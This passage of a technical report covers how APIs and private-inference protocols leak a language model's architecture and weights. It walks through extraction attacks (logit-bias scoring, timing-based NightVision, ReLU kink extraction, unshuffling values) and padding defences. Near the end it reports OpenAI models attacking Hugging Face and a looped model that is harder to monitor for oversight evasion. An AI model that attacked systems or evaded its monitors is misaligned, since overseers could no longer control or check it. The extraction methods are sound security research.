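Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number they chose, called the logit bias, to the score of any token. Companies offered this feature so that customers could make the model more or less likely to use certain words.

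Together, these two features expose every score. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 10 and another token has a score of 2. The customer adds a bias of 20 to the second token, which raises its score to 22 and puts it in the top five. The second token's log-probability is now 12 above the first's. Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −8, so the second token's true score is 8 below the first's. One query can do this for four tokens, and the customer can repeat it for as many others as it needs. Finding d takes only somewhat more than d tokens.

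With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, for $1 and $2 respectively. Recovering the whole output matrix W, up to an unknown change of coordinates, cost another few dollars, for a total under $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers but asked them not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo dimensions.

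OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model chose and no longer offered a logit bias.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested hiding the model's true hidden dimension by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. They used this method to make GPT-2 small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. The method changes only the last step, so it would not fool the client of an interactive protocol, who handles arrays of the true width in every block.

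### Protocols that return every score

If a private inference protocol gives the client the score of every token, it can expose the information that the API changes blocked. Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct those scores four tokens at a time.

This doesn't reveal the hidden dimension of a BERT model that sorts documents into two categories. The model returns only two scores, so the rank can't exceed two, while the hidden dimension is 768. But Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so about 4,100 full lists of scores are enough. You et al. needed 21.6 seconds to process 128 tokens. At that speed, 4,100 queries would take about 25 hours. If the protocol returned scores for all 128 positions, 33 queries would be enough, and they would take about 12 minutes.

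In an interactive protocol the client already knows d, but it can also recover most of the information in W from the full scores. For Llama-3-8B, W has 525 million weights, and the change of coordinates that remains unknown has only about 17 million numbers. The protocol is supposed to hide the weights, but its security proof would still hold because the client computes this information from the output.

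In a non-interactive protocol, returning the scores would undo any effort to hide d.

The small errors in CKKS results probably wouldn't conceal the hidden dimension. Khilar added random noise to the scores of a toy model with 64 dimensions. Even when the noise was as large as the scores, the steepest drop still came at 64. The reconstruction of W got worse in proportion to the noise, so noise protects these weights better than it protects the hidden dimension.

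Carlini and colleagues propose watching for suspicious queries as one defence. A server that can't read the prompts can still count a client's queries, but it can't detect that they are gibberish.

The safer design is to choose the token under encryption and return only that token, as NEXUS and the system of Kanpak and Unat do. Skipping this step to save time reveals part of the model.

### One log-probability per token, plus timing

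Ellis and colleagues tested whether the newer restrictions are enough. Their attack, NightVision, uses the log-probability of the chosen token and the API's response time.

The rank argument requires scores for the same tokens under many prompts, but the API now reveals a token's log-probability only when the model outputs that token. NightVision therefore looks for prompts that spread the probability of the next token over many candidates. Strings of five random characters, including Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, work well. The attack also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 2, the highest value most APIs allow. For one such prompt, this reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%.

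NightVision sends each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times. It then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared under every remaining prompt. The resulting table must have more than d tokens and more than d prompts. Its spectrum falls off gradually, so the attack finds the bend in the curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

The attack's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by an average of 23% across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The attack got the exact value for four models and came within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, probably because the table was too small even with a million samples per prompt.

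For depth, NightVision sends long prompts and asks for almost no output, so that most of the time goes into reading the prompt. Ellis and colleagues model that time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where ℓ is the length of the prompt, and β and α come from timing open models of known size. The slope gives the product of L and d. If the product is 131,072 and d is 4,096, the model has 32 blocks. If the attacker wrongly believes that d is 2,048, it will conclude that there are 64.

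An attacker who assumes a Llama-style block can calculate the total number of weights, or parameter count, from d and L. With the proportions of Llama-3-8B, each block has about 13d² weights. For d = 4,096 and L = 32, that makes 7.0 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add another billion. NightVision takes the proportions for feed-forward width and the sharing of keys and values from known models instead of measuring them.

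When given the correct hidden dimension, the attack estimated depth and parameter count with an average error of about 53% on models with at least 3 billion weights. Ellis and colleagues also ran the attack using its own estimates of the hidden dimension, on models with 4 to 30 billion weights. At the largest budget, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Below 3 billion weights, the timing method's errors often exceeded 100%.

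### Whether the budget is realistic

NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, and about 800 billion at its largest setting. That is 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack needs. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, attacking one model would cost between $200,000 and $800,000.

Time and detection are probably bigger obstacles than money. Each call uses about 40 tokens, so the attack makes between 5 and 20 billion calls. At 1,000 calls per second, that takes between 58 and 231 days. Fewer calls would be enough if the API returned many samples for one prompt. Even so, a provider with even minimal traffic monitoring should notice a customer who sends the same five meaningless characters a million times.

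A wider model would cost more to attack, since the table has to be larger than d. The models in the test had hidden dimensions of at most 4,096, while the largest Llama from 2023 already had 8,192. Ellis and colleagues ran all their tests on their own servers. They did not try the timing method on commercial mixture-of-experts services, where other customers' requests and unknown hardware would disturb the measurements. A well-funded competitor could attempt the attack on a frontier model, but at present it would pay a lot of money for a rough estimate.

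The timing measurements alone take only 10 million tokens, which cost ten dollars at the same price. They give the product of depth and hidden dimension if the attacker can calibrate them to the provider's hardware.

### Estimating size from what a model has memorised

Two other methods from 2026 use only the text of the answers. They estimate the parameter count, and they cost far less.

Li (2026) observes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model has to store arbitrary facts because it can't work them out by reasoning. Earlier experiments found that language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. On 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage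 points for every tenfold increase in size.

Li then reversed the relationship to estimate size from accuracy. For open models left out of the calibration, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy follows the total number of weights more closely than the number active for each token, which makes sense if the experts store different facts.

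*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models have memorized texts that nearly all of them were trained on, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each prompt gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens, and the model must predict the next word. The test takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens per model, tens of thousands of times fewer tokens than NightVision uses.

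For 19 open dense models, every size estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gives only lower bounds. All 16 bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so a model with a lower bound of 111 billion weights can have a trillion.

The two methods give these figures for closed models, with Li's estimates taken from whichever version of the model scored higher.

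| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
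| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 trillion | 0.2 to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |

The figures are compatible, but mainly because Li's ranges are wide and Nikolić's bounds are low. Li calibrated on only two open models with more than about a trillion weights, so the estimates at the top of the table are less certain than the stated ranges suggest. Small differences in accuracy also produce large differences in estimated size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion weights, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which gives 3.5 trillion.

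Refusals distort the estimates further. Li's method puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion weights and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the later model refusing more often, and doesn't take it as evidence that the model is smaller. A company could therefore lower the estimate by training its model to refuse obscure questions. Nikolić's method similarly depends on the company not having made its model forget famous texts.

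Neither method reveals anything about the model's shape. The blocks of BERT-base have 85 million weights in total, as would 3 blocks with a hidden dimension of 1,536 or 48 blocks with a hidden dimension of 384.

### Recovering small networks exactly

An attacker can recover a small network's entire architecture by querying it. Two papers from September 2026 describe attacks that use the kink in ReLU, the point where a neuron's input crosses zero and its output starts to rise.

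A network with a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(3x − 6), has a kink at x = 2. The attacker can detect it by computing f(x + 0.1) + f(x − 0.1) − 2f(x). At x = 3 the result is 3.3 + 2.7 − 6 = 0, because the function is straight there. At x = 2 it is 0.3 + 0 − 0 = 0.3. In a network with many inputs, the attacker finds kinks and repeats the test there in different directions, which reveals the neuron's weights up to a common factor. After recovering all the neurons in the first layer, the attacker can subtract their effect and move on to the next layer.

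Earlier attacks of this kind required the number of neurons in each layer in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead guesses the number, from one upward. If the guess is 23 and the layer has 20 neurons, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, because the three extra neurons contribute nothing. The attack identifies the last hidden layer by the kinks its neurons cause in the output. Each of these neurons feeds directly into the output, so its kink always has the same size. In earlier layers, the size depends on which later neurons are active.

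The attack recovered the depth and every width of all the networks it was tested on. The largest one listed has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. Attacking it took between 8 and 14 million queries, and between 44 minutes and two and a half hours, depending on the variant.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional image classifiers. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. A 5 × 5 block of nonzero weights means a 5 × 5 filter, and the distance between neighbouring blocks gives the stride. Blocks cut off at the edge show that the layer adds a border of zeros. The attack works with either the network's raw scores or only the predicted label.

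For one network with two convolutional layers, recovering both the architecture and the weights from raw scores took 2^20.48 queries, or about 1.46 million. Recovering the architecture took 2^17.71 of these queries, or about 214,000. An attacker who wants only the architecture can stop after about 15% of the queries, and one who wants the weights needs no extra queries to learn the architecture.

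A client can recover a small enough classifier's filter sizes and strides from the outputs alone, which weakens the claim that Gazelle protects them.

Size is one obstacle to extending these attacks to language models. The network with two layers of 64 neurons has 55,050 weights, while Llama-3-8B has about 146,000 times as many. Carlini and colleagues list further obstacles. Language models use attention, normalisation and activation functions other than ReLU, and they return numbers of limited precision. They also take tokens as input, so a customer can't change the input by a tiny amount to look for a kink. Researchers have since extended the attacks to some other activation functions, but not to a full transformer.

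Private inference could remove one of these obstacles. In protocols where the client converts its own tokens to vectors, a dishonest client could submit any vector, including one that matches no token, and change it by as little as the number format allows. Nobody appears to have tried this, but the possibility gives designers another reason to do the token lookup on the server.

### What a protocol adds

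This table compares an interactive protocol with the other sources of information about a language model.

| Source | Hidden dimension | Depth | Feed-forward width and heads | Total weights | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive protocol | exact | exact | exact | exact or nearly so | one query |
| All output scores | usually exact or off by one | no | no | no | slightly more than d queries |
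| NightVision | 23% average error | about 53% if d is known | no | about 53% if d is known | over 200 billion tokens |
| Obscure facts | no | no | no | typically off by a factor of 1.5 | 1,400 questions |
| Famous texts | no | no | no | lower bound | 123,000 prompts |

An interactive protocol mainly adds precision. With one query, and often before the first answer arrives, the client learns exact values that an API customer could only approximate after months of queries. The client also learns the model's shape, including the feed-forward width and the number of heads, which none of these attacks recovers from a language model's answers. A competitor couldn't easily get this information elsewhere, though how much it would gain from it is a separate question.

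Some of these facts may be impossible to recover from outputs. Khilar took a toy feed-forward layer with 32 neurons and added two more that receive the same input and cancel each other out. Every output stayed the same, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by querying them. The client of an interactive protocol would see the new width of 34. It would also see that GPT-2 small has a hidden dimension of 768, while the output scores show 757.

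A protocol may reveal nothing about the model's total size beyond what the client can learn from its outputs. A carefully designed non-interactive protocol gives the client little more than an upper limit on the size, and the client can get a better estimate by asking the model 1,400 questions about obscure bridges and computer scientists.

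## What knowledge of the architecture is worth

A company that offers private inference through an interactive protocol gives every client the exact shape of its model. The case for worrying about this has four premises:

1. The company keeps its architecture secret.
2. Its clients couldn't learn the architecture some other way.
3. A competitor or an attacker could use the information.
4. The benefit to them would be large.

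Hiding the architecture of BERT, GPT-2 or Llama protects nothing, because their developers have published it. The case for hiding a frontier model's architecture is strong if the model contains a new kind of layer, and weak if the client would learn only the sizes of familiar layers.

### Which architectures are secret

Anthropic has stated its position most directly, in the December 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Anthropic says there that the parameter count and architecture of its Claude 4 models are proprietary, and that it withholds them "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It uses nearly the same words to explain why it withholds the size of its training data, the computing power it used and the cost of building the model. The statement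 shows that Anthropic treats its architecture as secret, but not that it considers the architecture especially valuable.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that the model used an unusual technique. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, identifies the model as a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same blocks several times. Kahn also reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

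Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Pachocki disclosed that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate a number of blocks from this.

Developers of open-weight models publish far more. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a family of models with 2.3 to 31 billion weights. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* gives the layout of one of them, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion weights. Attention covers only a window of nearby tokens in 25 of its 30 blocks and the whole text in the other five. The router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, and one more expert processes every token. The model uses about 3.8 billion weights per token.

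Looped designs are public too. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 blocks twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times. According to Raschka, the basic idea dates from a 2018 paper.

A competitor can therefore look up most of the likely ingredients of a frontier model, but not which ones OpenAI or Anthropic chose, or in what proportions. There may also be ingredients that nobody has published.

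A smaller company may instead want to hide which model it started from. Suppose the law firm's supplier advertises a legal model as its own but built it by fine-tuning Gemma 4. Gemma 4's architecture is public, so a client that counts 30 blocks and 128 experts could probably identify it. That might embarrass the supplier, and an attacker could download Gemma 4 and practise on it before attacking the supplier's model.

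### Other ways to learn the architecture

A client can estimate a model's size from its answers, but can't recover the full shape of a language model that way. Details of an architecture can also leak through people. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study from the US policy research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how AI companies lose technical secrets. The experts rated human intelligence-gathering and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability. Some said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The study lists 44 routes in nine categories, so closing the one through a protocol would leave many others open.

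The report about Astra shows how such a leak can happen without any protocol. It also shows that people and protocols reveal different things. A client in an interactive protocol learns the exact hidden dimension, which an insider may not remember, but the client may miss an idea that the insider could explain in a sentence.

Nanbeige is a looped model whose 22 blocks run twice, so a client would go through 44 blocks' worth of messages. Those messages would look the same if the model had 44 different blocks, because their lengths don't depend on the values of the weights. The client would count the steps correctly but miss the loop, and so overestimate the number of weights in the blocks by a factor of two.

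Some implementations would reveal the loop. The LayerNorm procedure of Zhu and colleagues makes each layer's trained scale and shift public. If a looped model used it, the client would see block 1's scale and shift again at block 23. Ouro's exit gate, a small trained function, helps determine which pass supplies the output. If the parties evaluated the gate after each pass, the extra step would show where each pass ended.

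Other looped models choose the number of passes separately for each token. Unless the parties ran the maximum number for every token, the traffic would reveal something about the client's text.

### What a competitor could do with the information

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count architecture among "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They contrast stolen weights, which a thief can run immediately, with insights, which have "generative" value because their new owner can use them in one model after another.

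Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards, though it would not have given them a model to sell. A private inference protocol would not have leaked the technique, however, because it is part of how a model is trained.

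The value of an insight also depends on who has it. A competitor needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen design, although someone without these resources could sell the design to a company that has them. The law firm would have little use for the hidden dimension of its supplier's model, but a rival AI company that signed up as a client might find it more useful. The RAND study does not estimate the value of individual insights, and it leaves companies to decide which ones need protection.

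Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that keeping algorithmic secrets could give American companies an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. But he was writing about major breakthroughs, and his examples were reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data, which are also training methods. His estimate is therefore little help in judging the harm from revealing the sizes of a model's layers.

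### How much past changes in architecture were worth

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which inventions reduced the computation needed to train language models. It measures each improvement by the computation it saves, so a method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10×.

Experiments compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got better, from 7.9× at a modest level of accuracy to 29× at a higher one. Extending the trend gave an advantage of about 77× for 2017 computing budgets and 352× for 2023 budgets.

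They estimated the total gain from all the changes they considered at 3,360×. Separate gains multiply, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's share is

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72,

or 72%. The table shows the shares of the other changes, calculated in the same way, and what the client of an interactive protocol would see of each.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share on a log scale | Visible to the client |
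|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% | yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× | 16% | only the model size |
| All smaller changes together | 2.6× | 12% | some of them |

Most of the smaller changes gave gains of less than 2× each. Newer activation functions helped a little, and newer normalisation methods helped somewhat more. The client would see both of these, but not the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, which also made a noticeable difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined 21.7× over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

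These figures are rough. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to far more computation than Gundlach and colleagues used in any run. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000×, which is 6.5 times their total. They did not study anything introduced after 2023, and they counted only savings in training computation. A change that makes training more stable or reduces the computation needed to produce answers could be valuable without showing up in their results.

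Still, the difference between 352× and less than 2× matters here. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017 and then offered it through an interactive protocol, it could have given away a very large advantage. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one architectural change that large in the whole period. A company whose model is a familiar transformer with a few adjustments has much less to lose if a protocol reveals its architecture.

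### Learning that a design works at scale

A competitor can also benefit from learning that a frontier developer uses an already public design. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small tests. A company might have to pay for a large training run to find out whether it works. Seeing the design in a successful frontier model would be good evidence and would cost much less.

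Looping is a good example. Raschka describes an experiment with Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that loops each token a different number of times. The ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, 135 million weights, but the looped version caught up at larger sizes and often beat it. A company that had tested only small models would probably have dropped the idea.

Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they thought other companies were likely to adopt looping and take it further. If they are right, knowing that OpenAI uses looping is useful to competitors even though the technique is old.

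The value of knowing the architecture is hard to estimate. Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies with 50% to 90% less computing power, a gain of 2× to 10×. Raschka's account is less favourable, because running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once and mainly saves memory for the weights. In the Mixture-of-Recursions experiment, several of the results were very close at the largest training budget. Raschka also thinks that Astra owes its performance mainly to better training recipes and data. If he is right, a competitor that copied only the loop would not reproduce most of that performance.

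### What the exact sizes are worth

An interactive protocol reveals a model's hidden dimension and depth more reliably than other facts about its architecture, but these two are probably among the least valuable to know. Gundlach and colleagues kept the ratio of depth to width constant in their scaling experiments, so their results don't show what a better ratio would be worth.

An older result suggests that knowing a model's exact dimensions is not worth much. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments on scaling, Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 blocks and a hidden dimension of 4,288 to one with 48 blocks and a hidden dimension of 1,600. The models had roughly the same number of weights, and their losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, were within 3% of each other. These models were small by today's standards, and at the frontier even a small improvement in loss can be expensive.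 But a competitor could start with the proportions of a good open-weight model and adjust them, so the exact numbers would save it little more than some tuning.

The total size may have more commercial value. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. The Gemma model with 25.2 billion weights uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, so it does about 7.6 billion operations. A client that knew these numbers for a closed model could estimate what each answer costs the company and negotiate a lower price. A competitor could work out how far it would have to cut its own costs. Both could already roughly estimate the total size by asking the model obscure questions, but not the share of weights that is active.

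The table ranks the facts by their likely value to a competitor.

| What the client learns | What a competitor gains | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of layer | a technique for all its future models | occasionally very large |
| A published design that works at frontier scale | saves an expensive test | moderate |
| Total and active weights | an estimate of running costs | moderate |
| Activation function and normalisation | a choice among known options | small |
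| Exact hidden dimension, depth, heads and feed-forward width | saves some tuning | small |

This ranking is a judgment. Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of techniques once everyone could use them, not the benefit of learning a competitor's choices. A direct test would be to give two teams the same budget, show only one of them a frontier model's architecture, and compare the models they train. No one appears to have run this test, and AI companies would be reluctant to supply the architecture.

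### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker may want to copy the company's current model instead of building a better one. The usual method is distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Kahn notes that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling frontier models on a large scale.

Distillation doesn't require a matching architecture. People usually use it to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that a copy of an image classifier could perform well even when its architecture differed from the original's. Any language model can likewise train on the text another one produces. A matching architecture might still make the copy more accurate or reduce the number of queries the attacker needs.

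The architecture matters more to someone who already has some of the weights. An attacker who has recovered a language model's output matrix, as Carlini and colleagues did, can reuse it unaltered only in a copy with the same hidden dimension. But the matrix already reveals that dimension, so the attacker learns nothing new from a protocol that leaks it.

Someone who steals all the weights gets most of the architecture with them. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online forum discussion, offers informal opinions on this. One participant says that a weight file lists the size of every array and usually gives it a helpful name. If the activation function is a standard one, the thief can try the common ones and see which works best. Another participant guesses that reconstructing the rest could take from many person-months to millions of person-years,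 depending on how many new ideas the design contains, but thinks that a thief who could get the weights could probably get the code as well.

A weight file can leave out the fact that a model loops through its blocks. Nanbeige's file contains 22 blocks, and their sizes don't show that the model runs them twice. The client of an interactive protocol would count 44. Someone would need both the file and the count to work out that there are two passes.

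### Attacks on shuffled inference

Knowledge of the architecture is most useful to an attacker when a protocol also exposes values from inside the model. Hybrid schemes that rely on shuffling expose these values so that the client can compute the nonlinear functions without encryption. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that avoiding encryption in this way can make a transformer tens of times faster. The server shuffles the values into a new random order for each query. With 100 values there are about 10^157 possible orders, so the designers assumed that the client could not undo the shuffle.

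The attack works without the client knowing the original order of a layer's values. Suppose the values are 0.31, 0.82 and 0.55, and the client receives them shuffled as 0.82, 0.31, 0.55. It then makes a second query that produces almost the same values, and receives 0.551, 0.819, 0.312. By matching each number to its nearest neighbour, the client can put the second list in the same order as the first.

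The client repeats this until it has enough matching lists from before and after a linear layer, then solves a system of linear equations for the weights. The rows and columns of the recovered matrices are in the wrong order, but the reordering is consistent, so the copied layers compute the same function.

Getting values that are almost the same is hard because changing even one token would usually move them too far. The attack instead uses small random rounding errors that the protocol introduces. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million weights, and recovered close approximations of the weights for about a dollar's worth of queries.

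As in other interactive protocols, the attacker knows the shape of every layer from the start, so it can work out how many equations it needs. A similar attack by Kim and Lee used 5,712 queries to recover all the linear layers of a ResNet-20 image classifier without error. Its query count also depends on the width of each layer.

Knowing the layer shapes also makes the stolen weights more useful. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest training a copy of the model starting from those weights, which works most directly if the copy's layers are the same size.

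Keeping the architecture out of the client's instructions would not stop these attacks, because the client can count the values in a list, whether or not it is told there are 768. The server would have to add dummy values to hide the number, and the client could still try to match the real ones between queries. Proper random masks would stop the attacks because they leave the client with no equations to solve.

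### Who wants the architecture disclosed

Some people outside the company have good reasons to want this information. Safety researchers objected to Astra's reported design because it could make monitoring harder. Reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps, which developers read to check for unauthorised actions. A model that makes repeated passes through the same blocks does some of its reasoning without writing it out.

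Kahn reports that OpenAI and outside evaluators relied on these written steps to reconstruct a July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by several OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Someone assessing this risk would want to know whether the model loops and how many times, and a company might consider those facts valuable secrets.

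Stanford's index requires even more: to get the point for a detailed description, a developer has to publish enough for an outsider to implement the whole architecture. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, for an arms control agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would make public nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Companies and governments would then know what others were building and could agree to ban designs they considered dangerous.

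Regulators can also get the information without making it public. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. The authorities must protect trade secrets. The Act also requires a public summary, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is about training data.

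Independent evaluators inside a company could also examine a model's architecture under a confidentiality agreement. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for placing such evaluators inside the two companies. Alternatively, a company might use cryptography to prove particular facts about a model while keeping it hidden.

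A leak through a protocol is a poor substitute for any of these. It reaches every paying client, including competitors, but may not reach the auditor. It can also be misleading, as it is with looped models.

Customers do get one practical benefit from knowing the architecture. If the law firm pays for a large model and the company quietly switches to a smaller one to save money, the firm will notice that the messages have shrunk. If the company hid the sizes of its layers, the firm would lose this check.

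## Padding the model to a standard size

A company that uses an interactive protocol can hide its model's exact sizes by adding parts that don't affect the answers. If it pads every model to 64 blocks and a hidden dimension of 8,192, clients will measure 64 and 8,192 whichever model is running. Juvekar and colleagues say in their paper on Gazelle that they could pad each layer and the number of layers "at a computational expense", but they don't say how much computation this would add. Two years later, Rathee and colleagues still listed hiding more of the network at minimal overhead as future work.

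Non-interactive protocols need padding less, because their clients never count blocks and the server can hide its running time by delaying its answers.

### Fake neurons in an early protocol

The idea of adding dummy parts is older than Gazelle. *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation* (Barni, Orlandi and Piva, 2006) could protect either the weights alone or both the weights and the activation functions. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) also kept both secret. The group's next paper, *Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008), explains how to disguise the number of neurons and the connections between them as well.

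The server arranges the model's hidden neurons, those between the input and the output, in a grid of layers of equal length and fills the empty positions with fake neurons. The fake neurons take inputs from earlier layers with random weights, but no real neuron uses their outputs. For each position, the server computes a weighted sum under encryption and sends it to the client. The client decrypts it, applies the activation function, encrypts the result and sends it back.

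To disguise the sums further, the server reshuffles the neurons before every run and flips the sign of each sum with probability one half. It can undo the flips afterwards because the activation function, a sigmoid, satisfies g(−a) = 1 − g(a). The client learns the number of layers in the grid, which equals the number of rounds, and an upper limit on the number of hidden neurons.

Piva and colleagues tested this on a network with 12 hidden neurons that tells sonar echoes off metal cylinders from echoes off rocks. The parties exchanged 153 kilobytes with five times as many positions as real neurons, and 579 kilobytes with 25 times as many. The running time also grew linearly, and Piva and colleagues recommend a factor of about ten as a reasonable compromise.

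The client still sees the magnitude of each sum, but not its sign. Piva and colleagues argue that the reshuffling stops the client from linking values from different runs, but this is doubtful because a client that submits the same input twice would get the same magnitudes in a new order. If the server drew new weights for the fake neurons each time, the client could also pick out the real neurons, since only their values would recur. Protocols that mask every value avoid this problem.

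### Adding blocks, neurons, heads and experts

With proper masks, the dummy weights in a transformer can be zeros. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) describes six ways to enlarge a transformer and proves that its outputs stay exactly the same. Gesmundo and Maile wanted to train the enlarged model further, but a company that only wants to hide its model's original size can skip that training.

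Depth is the easiest to pad. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the token's vector instead of replacing it:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

If the last matrix in each half and any bias after it are all zeros, both halves add nothing and x″ = x. The company can insert any number of these blocks anywhere, and their other weights can have any values.

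This works directly for models that normalise before each half, as GPT and Llama do. The original BERT normalises after each addition, so a dummy block would normalise the vector again and apply another trained scale and shift. The company can fix this by moving the scale and shift from the last real normalisation before the dummy block to the last normalisation inside it, and using a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 until then. This works because normalising an already normalised vector hardly changes it.

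To widen the feed-forward network, the company adds neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. *PolyDNN* (2021), which uses dummy nodes to hide a network from cloud providers, recommends zeroing the outgoing weights rather than the incoming ones because some activation functions produce a nonzero output from a zero input. A sigmoid, for example, turns 0 into 0.5.

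Developers already pad feed-forward networks for other reasons. Those in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-72B are 29,568 neurons wide, a width that is awkward to divide among eight graphics processors after quantisation. Qwen's documentation page *GPTQ* tells users to add 128 zero neurons, for a width of 29,696. It calls the two versions mathematically equivalent but warns that results may differ slightly in practice. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives the same padded width for the related Qwen2-VL-72B, so anyone who read only that file would get the feed-forward width wrong.

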